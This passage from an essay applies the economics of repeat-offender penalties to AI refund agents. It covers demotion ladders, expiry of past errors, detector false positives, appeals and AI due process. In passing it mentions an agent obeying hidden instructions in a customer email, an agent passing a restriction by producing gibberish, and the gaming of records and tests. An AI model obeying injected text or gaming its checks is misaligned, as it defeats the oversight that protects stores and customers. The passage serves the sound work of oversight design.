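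Nearly all wrong refunds are accidents in the everyday sense, so there are few deliberate offenders to single out. But an agent with a faulty instruction will probably give the next customer with the same kind of receipt the same wrong refund, contrary to Stigler's other claim, that an accident is unlikely to happen again. Some errors do pass. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in language-model agents, describes an agent that browsed redundantly and then got back on track just by continuing with its task. A deployer can often tell the two kinds of error apart by running the same request ten times, which is impossible with Anna's drive to work. An agent that gets it wrong every time has a fault, while one that gets it wrong once was probably unlucky.

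A second answer treats each offense as evidence about the offender. Stigler described setting a penalty as statistical inference, in which the authorities estimate a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of his behavior. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) builds this idea into a model with two kinds of gain. If its numerical example is applied to speeding, each fast trip causes $7,500 of harm. The driver's legitimate gain, such as reaching a hospital sooner, is worth $5,000 on some days and $10,000 on others. He also gets a thrill from endangering people, which is always worth $15,000 to some drivers and $25,000 to others.

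Society wants only the urgent trips, which have a legitimate gain of $10,000. A flat fine of $22,000 doesn't stop thrill-seekers from making pointless trips, which are worth $30,000 to them. A flat fine of $32,000 does, but it also stops calmer drivers from making urgent trips, which are worth $25,000 to them. Either flat fine leaves society $1,250 better off per driver over two periods. Charging $22,000 for the first offense and $32,000 for the second leaves it $1,875 better off, because the higher fine falls on people whose record suggests they are thrill-seekers.

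The result depends on the thrill being a lasting trait. Polinsky and Rubinfeld note that if both gains vary at random, repeat offenders are no different from anyone else, so there is no reason to punish them more. If only the thrill varies, penalties may even need to fall. The same condition applies to agents. If the store already knew that its agent had an error rate of exactly 0.5%, three errors in a day would be bad luck and shouldn't change anything. The errors matter because the rate is unknown and probably lasts until someone changes the system.

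This answer applies to agents better than any of the others. But *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* supports punishment that grows with the record when offenders differ from each other, and 50 sessions of the same agent don't differ. A separate record for each session would give the store 50 short records of one system, so it should keep one record for each version of the agent and compare versions.

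A third answer is that penalties teach people the rules. Miceli (2023), in *Expressive Law and Escalating Penalties*, supposes that some offenders don't know an act is illegal and will never repeat it once caught, however small the penalty. A token first penalty is enough for them, and a harsh second one deters everybody else. In the model, this beats a uniformly harsh penalty only if the share of unknowing offenders is at least

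harm ÷ (harm + cost of imposing a penalty heavy enough to deter)

If an offense does $500 of harm and the deterrent penalty costs $100 to impose, at least 83% of potential offenders must be honest people who didn't know the rule.

A stateless agent doesn't fit the model's main assumption, because it doesn't remember being caught. But the deployer may be the kind of offender Miceli describes. A store that didn't know its agent was misreading dates will usually fix the problem once someone points it out.

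Miceli's earlier paper offers a fourth answer, based on offenders whom no penalty will deter. If there are many of them, a heavy penalty for first offenses is expensive to impose, and it may be cheaper for the state to punish only second offenses. Everyone who could have been deterred then commits one offense. With $500 of harm per offense and 80% of people deterrable, leniency is cheaper if a deterrent penalty costs more than $2,000 to impose, because at $2,000 the cost of punishing the other 20% (0.2 × $2,000) equals the harm prevented (0.8 × $500).

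If agents don't respond to threats, they are all undeterrable in this sense, and a deployer can only stop the act. Miceli mentions incapacitation as a possible reason for treating repeat offenders more harshly, but objects that it can't explain why fines rise. That objection is a serious problem for a theory of speeding tickets, but it doesn't apply to a deployer that lowers an agent's spending limit, because the lower limit isn't a fine.

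Two further explanations for escalating penalties have little relevance to a stateless agent, which neither gains experience of evading checks nor looks for another job. Some economists argue that experienced offenders get better at avoiding arrest, so their penalties must rise to compensate. But the legal scholar David Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, argued that repeat offenders are more likely to be caught, which would justify lower penalties. Others point out that a criminal record already shuts people out of legal jobs, which leaves them less to lose the next time.

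### The ladder step by step

The first sanction for a person is a warning, which made drivers slightly safer. A warning gives a stateless agent only a description of the error, and only if the deployer adds one to its prompt. Adding a threat to the prompt might even backfire.

The first step after an agent makes an error should be for people to check its work more closely. After the first wrong refund, someone could rerun the request, read the log and check a larger share of the agent's refunds for a week. Stigler noted that the chance of catching an offender rises after each arrest because the police learn his habits. A deployer can deliberately create the same effect by checking more, which is useful whether the first error was a one-off or a sign of a lasting fault.

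The next step, a narrower limit or required human approval, should take effect when the agent's estimated error rate passes the threshold for that kind of action.

A fixed-term suspension is much harder to justify. Suppose the agent issues 100 large refunds a day and its true error rate has risen to 3%, which costs the store $1,500 a day. Suspending it for ten days prevents $15,000 in losses, though staff must issue the refunds in the meantime. A month's suspension might make a driver regret his phone calls, but the agent doesn't change while it is switched off, so the losses resume at the same rate when it returns on the eleventh day.

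A suspended agent also produces no new evidence. After ten days without work, the store's estimate of the error rate is still 1.33%, because it has seen only three errors in 100 refunds. If people approve each refund instead, the store pays $500 a day and sees 1,000 more decisions over the same ten days. About 30 of them will be errors, which raises the estimate to 2.6%, close to the true rate, and can help engineers find the cause. Suspension makes sense when nobody is available to review the work, or when an error would be too serious to risk even with a reviewer. It should end when the problem is solved, as the FAA's indefinite suspension does, rather than on a set date.

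Once someone has found the cause and made a change, a test should replace both the warning and the suspension. Rerunning the failed requests shows whether the fix works on them, but the change may have broken something else, so the store should also replay a sample of past refunds whose correct outcome it knows. The sample has to be larger than most people would expect. If the store required 300 refunds without an error, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would fail about 78% of the time. With 3,000 refunds and up to 20 errors allowed, the same agent would pass about 92% of the time, while one with an error rate of 1% would pass less than 4% of the time.

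A demoted agent can be tested on 3,000 past requests before its permissions are restored, far more trials than a pilot could fly to regain a certificate. Engineers may tune the agent to the test, so they shouldn't see the sample in advance. The agent should also spend its first weeks back under closer review, because old requests can't represent new ones.

If repairs keep failing, the last step is to permanently withdraw the agent from that kind of action or replace it. The store should do this when the agent and its reviewers cost more than staff working without it. The store shouldn't skip the earlier steps without a reason, because it may discard an agent that needed only a one-line fix.

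### When several errors should count as one

Suppose an AI agent misreads dates like 04/05, and this causes all three wrong refunds in a batch of 100. The number of errors that should go on its record depends on whether anyone has fixed the fault.

Until then, all three errors count, because customers will keep getting wrong refunds at that rate. But they count only against the kind of request that triggers the fault. If 20 of the 100 refunds involved dates written in figures, the agent got three of those 20 wrong and none of the other 80. The store can require approval only for refunds with such dates, which would cost $100 a day instead of $500 for all 100.

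After the fix, the three errors count as one piece of evidence that the agent can have faults the launch tests missed. Counting them once gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67%, and the agent can go back to acting alone if it passes its test. Counting them separately would keep the estimate at 1.33%, and the agent would still need approval because of a problem that no longer exists.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) tested a similar mistake in a simulation of agents that update their beliefs and decide when to escalate. Agents that treated correlated successive signals as independent double-counted evidence and became overconfident. Belief updating still had a lower total cost than a well-tuned fixed rule, though its advantage shrank. Double-counting is therefore worth avoiding, but it doesn't justify abandoning estimates.

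If the same error returns after a fix, it should count for more than an ordinary error. The FAA treats breaches with a common cause as repeated violations, which seems to conflict with counting them once. The two rules are compatible if breaches with a common cause count once before a correction and as repeated violations after it. A date error that comes back is evidence about the repair as well as the agent, so the store should require a stricter test before accepting another fix from the same engineers.

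Deployers might abuse the rule by blaming every error on one cause. To prevent this, the store could count several errors as one only if a single change fixes all the failed requests.

### Why small steps are still worth having

Even if demotion follows expected harm, one reason to keep steps between full autonomy and shutdown is that they preserve the work the agent does well. Suppose an agent handles 400 refunds a day, 100 of them large, and a person paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes to issue or check one. Switching the agent off costs the store $2,000 a day in staff time. Requiring approval for only the large refunds costs $500 a day, so a false alarm wastes a quarter as much.

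Small samples can also hide a fault. An agent with a true error rate of 2%, high enough by any calculation that its refunds should need approval, will make two or fewer errors in its first 100 refunds about 68% of the time. A light first step lets the store act on weak evidence and reverse the decision if better evidence calls for it. This is Stigler's argument for a light first penalty, without his assumption that the offender has learned anything.

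The last reason is that deployers do respond to incentives. In Stigler's example, a thief who loses his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If a payment company shut down any agent after one wrong refund, a store that had made a small mistake would have nothing more to lose by hiding a big one. If the first step were extra checks instead, the store would have a reason to report the error and would still have an agent to lose afterward.

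The person at the store is also the one a sanction can reach. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who finds that for two thousand years the law has controlled nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, through human officeholders whom it can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents sometimes have no such person behind them. A payment company could require a named person behind an agent before letting it move money.

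A record that builds up may influence that person more than a bill does. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly, but higher fines with extra penalty points reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. The extra points also led more drivers to name someone else as the driver, so some of the reduction could be offenses recorded against other people. A store facing a published ladder of sanctions would have a similar reason to blame another company's software for its agent's errors.

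The payment company can reduce that temptation by keeping separate records for the agent and the store. The agent's limits would depend only on its estimated error rate and the cost of its errors, whoever caused them. The store's penalties, such as higher fees or a longer wait before its next agent can act alone, would depend on whether the store reported errors promptly and fixed their causes.

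## Expiry of past offenses and rights of appeal for AI agents

A payment company that keeps separate records for agents and stores has to decide how long an error stays on each record and who may dispute it. Systems for people already have such rules. German driving points expire on a date the driver can calculate, warnings at British workplaces lapse after some months, and a pilot can appeal a suspension to an independent board. Whether a deployer should copy these rules depends on why they exist.

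### Why human records expire

Records of people's offenses expire for four main reasons. The prospect of a clean record encourages people to improve, those they harmed should eventually forgive them, people change, and old offenses are weak evidence of how someone behaves now.

The incentive works on a clerk who knows that her warning will lapse if she is careful for a year. A stateless agent can't look forward to a clean record, and Kolt notes that agents may not be sensitive to reputational harm either. An agent with a goal and a view of its own record might respond differently. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a fined company could earn relief through clean rounds, but not while the market was still too concentrated. The program issued 427 fines and only 30 credits over 90 runs, so the hope of earning a credit probably explains little of the drop in collusion.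 The store that runs a refund agent can look forward to lower fees, so the incentive is a good reason for errors to expire on the store's record but a weak reason for them to expire on the agent's.

Forgiveness depends on the people who suffered the harm. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether the public wants to punish AI. In one set of studies, participants wanted to punish AI systems but doubted that punishment would deter the systems or give anyone retribution. In another, people gave up money to reduce the payout to a computer that had cheated them, and later recognized that money means nothing to a computer. If people can resent a machine, they can perhaps forgive one too, but repair probably matters more than the passage of time. The paper cites research suggesting that effective repair can defuse the desire to punish. A customer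 who has his money back and an apology from the store has little reason to care how long the error stays on record.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the parties dealing with an AI agent narrow its standing in proportion to a verified breach and restore it only after a remedy. The legal person behind the agent would bear the effects. The proposal draws on the example of a hunting band whose members sanctioned an accomplished hunter until he rejoined them. It leaves open whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct.

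People change on their own, so a driver who ran red lights at 19 may be careful at 25. But a refund agent with the same model, instructions and tools in December as in June will make the same kinds of mistakes. It changes when somebody changes it, so an expiry rule for agents can use the date of that change.

Old evidence is weak for agents too, because customers' requests and store policies change, but this applies to an agent's old successes as much as to its old errors. A driver's record contains only offenses, whereas an agent's usually also includes thousands of correct refunds, so erasing only the errors would distort it. The time limit that protects pilots from stale cases matters less for a deployer that keeps complete logs.

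### Three ways for an error to expire

Suppose a refund agent makes three wrong refunds on June 1 because it misreads dates. The store could let those errors expire after 90 days, after 1,000 further refunds, or when engineers change the agent. By September 1, the errors would have expired under the first rule but might still count under the other two.

| What happened after June 1 | 90-day rule | 1,000-refund rule | Change rule |
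|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used or changed the agent | Errors expired | Errors count | Errors count |
| The agent issued 5,000 more refunds, unchanged | Errors expired | Errors expired | Errors count |
| Engineers replaced the model on June 3, and the agent has issued 50 refunds since | Errors expired | Errors count | Errors expired |

Calendar-based expiry works worst for the idle agent. The agent has shown no improvement since June and still misreads dates, yet the store would restore its full limit in September. The same period also covers very different amounts of work, since an agent that issues 400 refunds a day issues 36,000 in ninety days, while one that issues two a day issues only 180.

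Sanctions on AI agents can expire after a number of actions. *MiniRep* (2026), which combines the answers of several AI agents according to their records, lets an agent regain influence only after it makes enough proposals that the detector doesn't flag. An unreadable answer counts neither for nor against the agent, but it uses up one task of a three-task restriction. An agent could therefore get through the restriction by producing gibberish, though its record of suspicious behavior would remain.

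A deployer can also inflate an action count. The refund agent could issue 1,000 store credits of a dollar each so that its three wrong refunds drop off its record. The store should therefore count only actions of the same kind and similar size.

Even if errors never expire, they count for less as an agent accumulates good results. The store estimated the agent's error rate by combining its record with a launch test that had one error in 200. If the three errors came from 100 refunds and the agent then issued 5,000 more without a mistake, the estimate would fall to 4 ÷ 5,300, or about 0.08%. An expiry rule therefore matters most for agents that have done little work since their errors.

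Designers disagree about how an idle period should affect trust. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), a model of trust between parties that both cooperate and compete, damage to a reputation fades by about 3% per period, so half of it is gone after 23 quiet periods. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) covers skills, the add-ons that extend what an agent can do. There, trust instead halves about every 69 days without an update, because unpatched security holes and outdated components pile up. An update triggers a fresh assessment. Johnson leaves an idle agent's score unchanged but reduces the amount of evidence behind it.

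Johnson's rule is the best default because an idle agent has given no new evidence for raising or lowering trust. Lowering trust during idle periods makes sense for software that attackers are studying while nobody maintains it. Letting the damage from past offenses fade over time suits people, who forget and change.

### Aging a record of 90 good and 10 bad outcomes

An agent with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a score of 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9. Deleting the bad outcomes raises the score to 1. Halving both counts leaves 45 good and five bad, so the score is still 0.9 but rests on half as much evidence. If the agent then makes ten errors in a row, its score falls to 0.9 if the bad outcomes were deleted and to 0.75 if both counts were halved.

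| What the store does | Good | Bad | Score | Score after ten new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Deletes the bad outcomes | 90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Halves both counts | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

If the store deletes the old errors, the agent can make ten more before its error count returns to its previous level. Halving both counts instead makes new errors lower the score faster, which is appropriate when most of the evidence is old.

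Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases multiplies both counts by e^(−0.01t), where t is the number of rounds since the agent was last active, so the counts halve about every 69 rounds of inactivity. Johnson doesn't claim that 0.01 is the best rate.

The score alone would leave an idle agent's authority unchanged forever, so the store also needs to check the count of outcomes behind it. It could require a count of at least 60 before an agent acts alone. An agent that starts with 100 would then fall below the minimum after 51 idle rounds and return to supervised work. This would be a precaution rather than a demotion, since the agent did nothing wrong.

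If the store ages only part of its evidence, an agent's estimated error rate can fall while the agent is idle. Three errors in 100 refunds, added to the launch test, gave an estimate of 4 ÷ 300, or 1.33%, which was above the 1% at which human approval of large refunds pays for itself. If a round is a day, the refund record loses half its weight after 69 idle days. Halving that record but not the launch test lowers the estimate to 2.5 ÷ 250, or exactly 1%, which puts the agent at the threshold for acting alone, and the estimate keeps falling after that. Halving both gives 2 ÷ 150, which is still 1.33%. Johnson's formula avoids the problem because it also shrinks the counts that every agent starts with.

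### When the agent changes

An agent's old record may be of very little use once someone replaces the model behind it. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that agents offering services to other agents publish dated evidence of their reliability. For example, an agent might claim 91% accuracy on a named benchmark for the next thirty days, using a given version of its model. If the provider changes the model, the evidence expires at once and the agent must provide new evidence. Mittal argues for the design from economic theory and hasn't tested it.

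A store that rents its model from another company may not know when the model has changed. Mittal suggests testing an agent with tasks whose answers the caller already knows. If a change raised the agent's error rate to 10%, the agent would make at least one error in a daily batch of 20 test refunds about 88% of the time.

A store might also make a trivial change to erase a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model of agent markets, separates an agent's reputation score from the depth of its track record, and an agent that takes a fresh identity loses both. That loss deters an agent with a long, good record much more than one with a short, bad record, which has almost nothing to lose. Under the store's formula, rewording the prompt would lower the estimated error rate from 1.33% to the launch figure of 0.5%.

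To prevent this, the store should start every new version under human approval and make it pass a test that includes the requests earlier versions got wrong. The June errors would then stop counting toward the score but stay in the test permanently. The payment company can keep counting failed versions on the store's record, because a store on its fifth version in a year has a problem that changing the model won't fix.

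### What an appeal is for

An appeal can correct a mistake, show how often the decider is wrong, and give the accused the dignity of being heard. When Dana appealed to arbitration, she got her job back, the store learned that its managers couldn't skip steps, and someone who could overrule her manager listened to her side.

Correcting mistakes is just as useful for agents, since a store loses money when it restricts a good one. Checking the decider matters even more, because one faulty detector can restrict thousands of agents. But the check works only if someone other than the original decider hears the appeals and counts the results. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) examined 86 clauses from laws drafted by AI agents, and 27 of them required due process or a judicial process without naming anyone to decide. A company policy that promises a "review" of every restriction has the same gap if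 it doesn't name the reviewer. Johnson sends disputes over accepted contributions to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers.

As far as anyone knows, today's agents gain nothing from a hearing, but customers and staff may. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's response to harm by AI leaves victims unsatisfied, and call for research on what would satisfy them. A hearing in which a customer learns why the agent refused his refund might help, whatever happens to the agent.

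### When most flags are wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when violations are rare. Suppose 0.5% of an agent's actions are violations, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the proper actions. In 10,000 actions:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 47.5 |
| Proper actions | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 246.5 |

About 19% of the flags (47.5 of 246.5) are correct. The other 81% are false positives, and that share is so high because proper actions far outnumber improper ones.

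A ladder that counts flags would punish good agents for the detector's mistakes. An agent that never makes an error would still collect three or more flags in 100 refunds about 32% of the time, and it would be demoted if the store cut the agent's refund limit after three flags.

If a second, independent detector with the same accuracy also flags an action, the chance of a violation rises from 19% to about 92%. But independence is hard to get. Mittal points out that agents with similar training and prompts often make identical mistakes. A person who checks the receipt, or a program that compares it with the order database, is a better second check than another copy of the same model.

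Appeals alone won't show how accurate the detector is, because stores, like innocent drone pilots, may not bother to contest a small penalty. The payment company should therefore check a random sample of flags, including those nobody disputes. If four in five flags in the sample are wrong, engineers can adjust the detector. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would make about 70% of flags right, which would help more agents than individual appeals could.

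### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a flag costs money, and the reviewer may also clear an agent that really is faulty. A review is worth having when

w × a × L > c + (1 − w) × b × H

Here w is the share of flags that are wrong, and a is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a wrong flag. L is the loss from leaving a good agent restricted, and c is the cost of the review. The last term covers the reviewer's mistakes, where b is the chance of clearing a faulty agent and H is the resulting loss.

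Suppose a flag on an AI agent leads a store to require approval for all 100 of the agent's large refunds each day for ten days. The approvals cost $500 a day, so the store wastes $5,000 if the flag is wrong. If the flag is right, the agent has a fault that makes 3% of these refunds wrong, at $500 each. Clearing the faulty agent would save $500 a day in approvals but lose $1,500 a day in wrong refunds, a net loss of $10,000 over the ten days. A review takes two hours and costs $60. The reviewer recognizes 90% of wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5% of faulty agents.

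With 81% of flags wrong, a review saves about $3,630 on average and costs about $160, including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Reviews remain worthwhile as long as more than about 11% of flags are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, a review would save $225 and cost $535, so the store would do better to trust the detector and spend the reviewer's time on the random sample.

This calculation leaves out customers, who wait longer while the agent is restricted. Counting their delays would raise L and make reviews worthwhile even for somewhat better detectors.

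### Who would appeal, and on what grounds

Several parties could contest a sanction on an agent. The deployer would do so most often, for example when a payment company cuts its agent's limit. The developer of the underlying model also has reason to contest it, because other deployers may restrict their own agents if the model is blamed. A user, such as a customer, may contest a refusal or a payment that a store wants back.

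Users are in the weakest position to appeal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a survey of agent designs, found only one that clearly gave people a way to contest what an agent did, and that one came from general work on contestable AI, not from a running agent. Only two clearly described how to undo an action. People who didn't set the agent to work are worst off, because without a notice and an identifier for the action, they can't find the process they would be contesting. A store could solve much of this cheaply by putting a reference number on every decision its agent makes. But a user's appeal should decide only the disputed refund, not the agent's authority, because customers who tried to cheat will also complain about being blocked.

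An appeal on the agent's behalf could rest on four main grounds, and a successful one doesn't always mean that the restriction should end.

| Ground | Example | What happens to the record | What happens to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | Another agent issued the refund from the same account | The error moves to the other agent | Ends at once |
| Faulty tool | The receipt reader returned the wrong date | The error moves to the tool | Covers every agent that uses the tool until someone repairs it |
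| Bad instruction | The prompt still gave a 30-day return period after the store cut it to 14 | The error moves to the store's configuration | Ends when the store corrects the prompt and the agent passes a test |
| Poisoned input | A customer's email contained hidden text telling the agent to pay | The error stays, because the agent obeyed | Ends when the agent resists the same trick in tests |

If a clerk is warned for an error caused by a broken scanner, an arbitrator would probably take the warning off her file. An AI agent with a broken receipt reader has the same excuse, but the next customer will still get the wrong refund. Of the grounds for appeal, only wrong attribution shows that the agent's own setup wasn't the problem. The other grounds mainly help the store find what to fix and decide who should pay for it.

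### What an agent's explanation is worth

An agent asked about a wrong refund can always give a fluent account of what happened. But Mittal notes that language models judge their own competence poorly, so an agent can describe itself with complete confidence and be wrong.

An agent's explanation is strong evidence that it was wrongly flagged only if an agent that broke a rule would be much less likely to give it. Suppose an agent that the detector flagged by mistake defends its decision 95% of the time, and an agent that broke a rule does so 90% of the time. If the chance that the flag was wrong is 81% before the defense, it rises to only 82% afterward.

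The agent's explanation is more useful as a lead. If the agent claims that the receipt reader gave it April 5, the reviewer can check the log to see what the reader returned, then rerun the request with the correct date. If the agent now gets the refund right, the reviewer has good evidence of a faulty tool without having to trust the agent. Dana's arbitrator had no way to repeat the events of September 15 with a working scanner.

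### Restricting first and hearing later

If waiting would be dangerous, the FAA can ground a pilot and California can restrict a driverless fleet before any hearing. American courts use the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure someone is due. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. A payment company can weigh much the same things when it decides whether to restrict an agent before hearing from the agent's store.

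Restricting first pays when

chance that the flag is right × loss while waiting > cost of the restriction while waiting

For the large refunds, a real fault costs $1,500 a day and human approval costs $500, so a flag must be at least one-third likely to be right to justify requiring approval. A single flag is only 19% likely to be right, so the store should check it first and at most hold the one suspicious payment. Two independent flags together are 92% likely to be right, which is well above the threshold.

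Supplier payments are different, and the store should stop them before it investigates. Suppose a wrong payment costs $50,000 and a faulty agent has a 5% chance of sending another in the hour that a check takes. If there is a 19% chance that the agent is faulty, the expected loss during the check is 0.19 × 0.05 × $50,000, or about $480. Delaying the payments for an hour costs almost nothing.

The decision on whether to keep the restriction also needs a deadline, as a grounded pilot's appeal has. Letting a restriction lapse when the reviewers miss the deadline makes sense for people, but with an agent it could restore full authority to a system that nobody has examined. It would be safer to pass the case to a more senior person and have the payment company cover the store's approval costs until someone decides.

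### Whether an agent could have a claim of its own

The appeals discussed so far serve people, but Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that some future AI systems might themselves be owed due process. They think current systems don't meet the leading criteria for being a natural person, which might include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, consciousness or sentience, and the ability to keep promises. Systems that met these criteria would have rights that a state could limit only through fair procedures, including notice, a hearing before an impartial judge, a reasoned decision and an appeal.

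Alexander and Simon would let the authorities switch off a dangerous system first and review the case afterward, as the law allows for quarantine. If a system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and current state are saved, it can resume where it stopped, so suspension restricts its liberty without ending its existence. Each system would name a representative in advance, because it would be switched off during its hearing. At regular reviews, the government might have to justify keeping it off, since a suspension that never ends amounts to deletion. On this view, lowering a spending limit would be much less serious than suspension or deletion, though the argument doesn't cover demotion directly.

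Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons and can take apart, and they reject the search for criteria of personhood. A society could make an agent open to sanctions without giving it the vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. It could also hold an agent responsible without giving it a right of appeal, or grant that right because appeals catch mistakes.

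The disagreement is about whether a state recognizes a right that already exists or creates one because it is useful. If rights exist independently, a society that denied hearings to AI persons would wrong them, even if its courts otherwise worked well. If societies create rights, the case for a hearing depends on what it does for everyone involved. The two views lead to the same conclusion for today's refund agents. Alexander and Simon tie responsibility for past conduct to a lasting identity, and they doubt that the many short-lived copies of a language model have such an identity.

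Appeals are difficult in practice when an agent has no owner to speak for it. When a court arrests a ship and the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues expect that some agents will outlive their owners or operate through anonymous companies, and they discuss guardians who would manage an agent's affairs and legal matters. A guardian could file the appeal, and customers who depend on the agent could contact the guardian.
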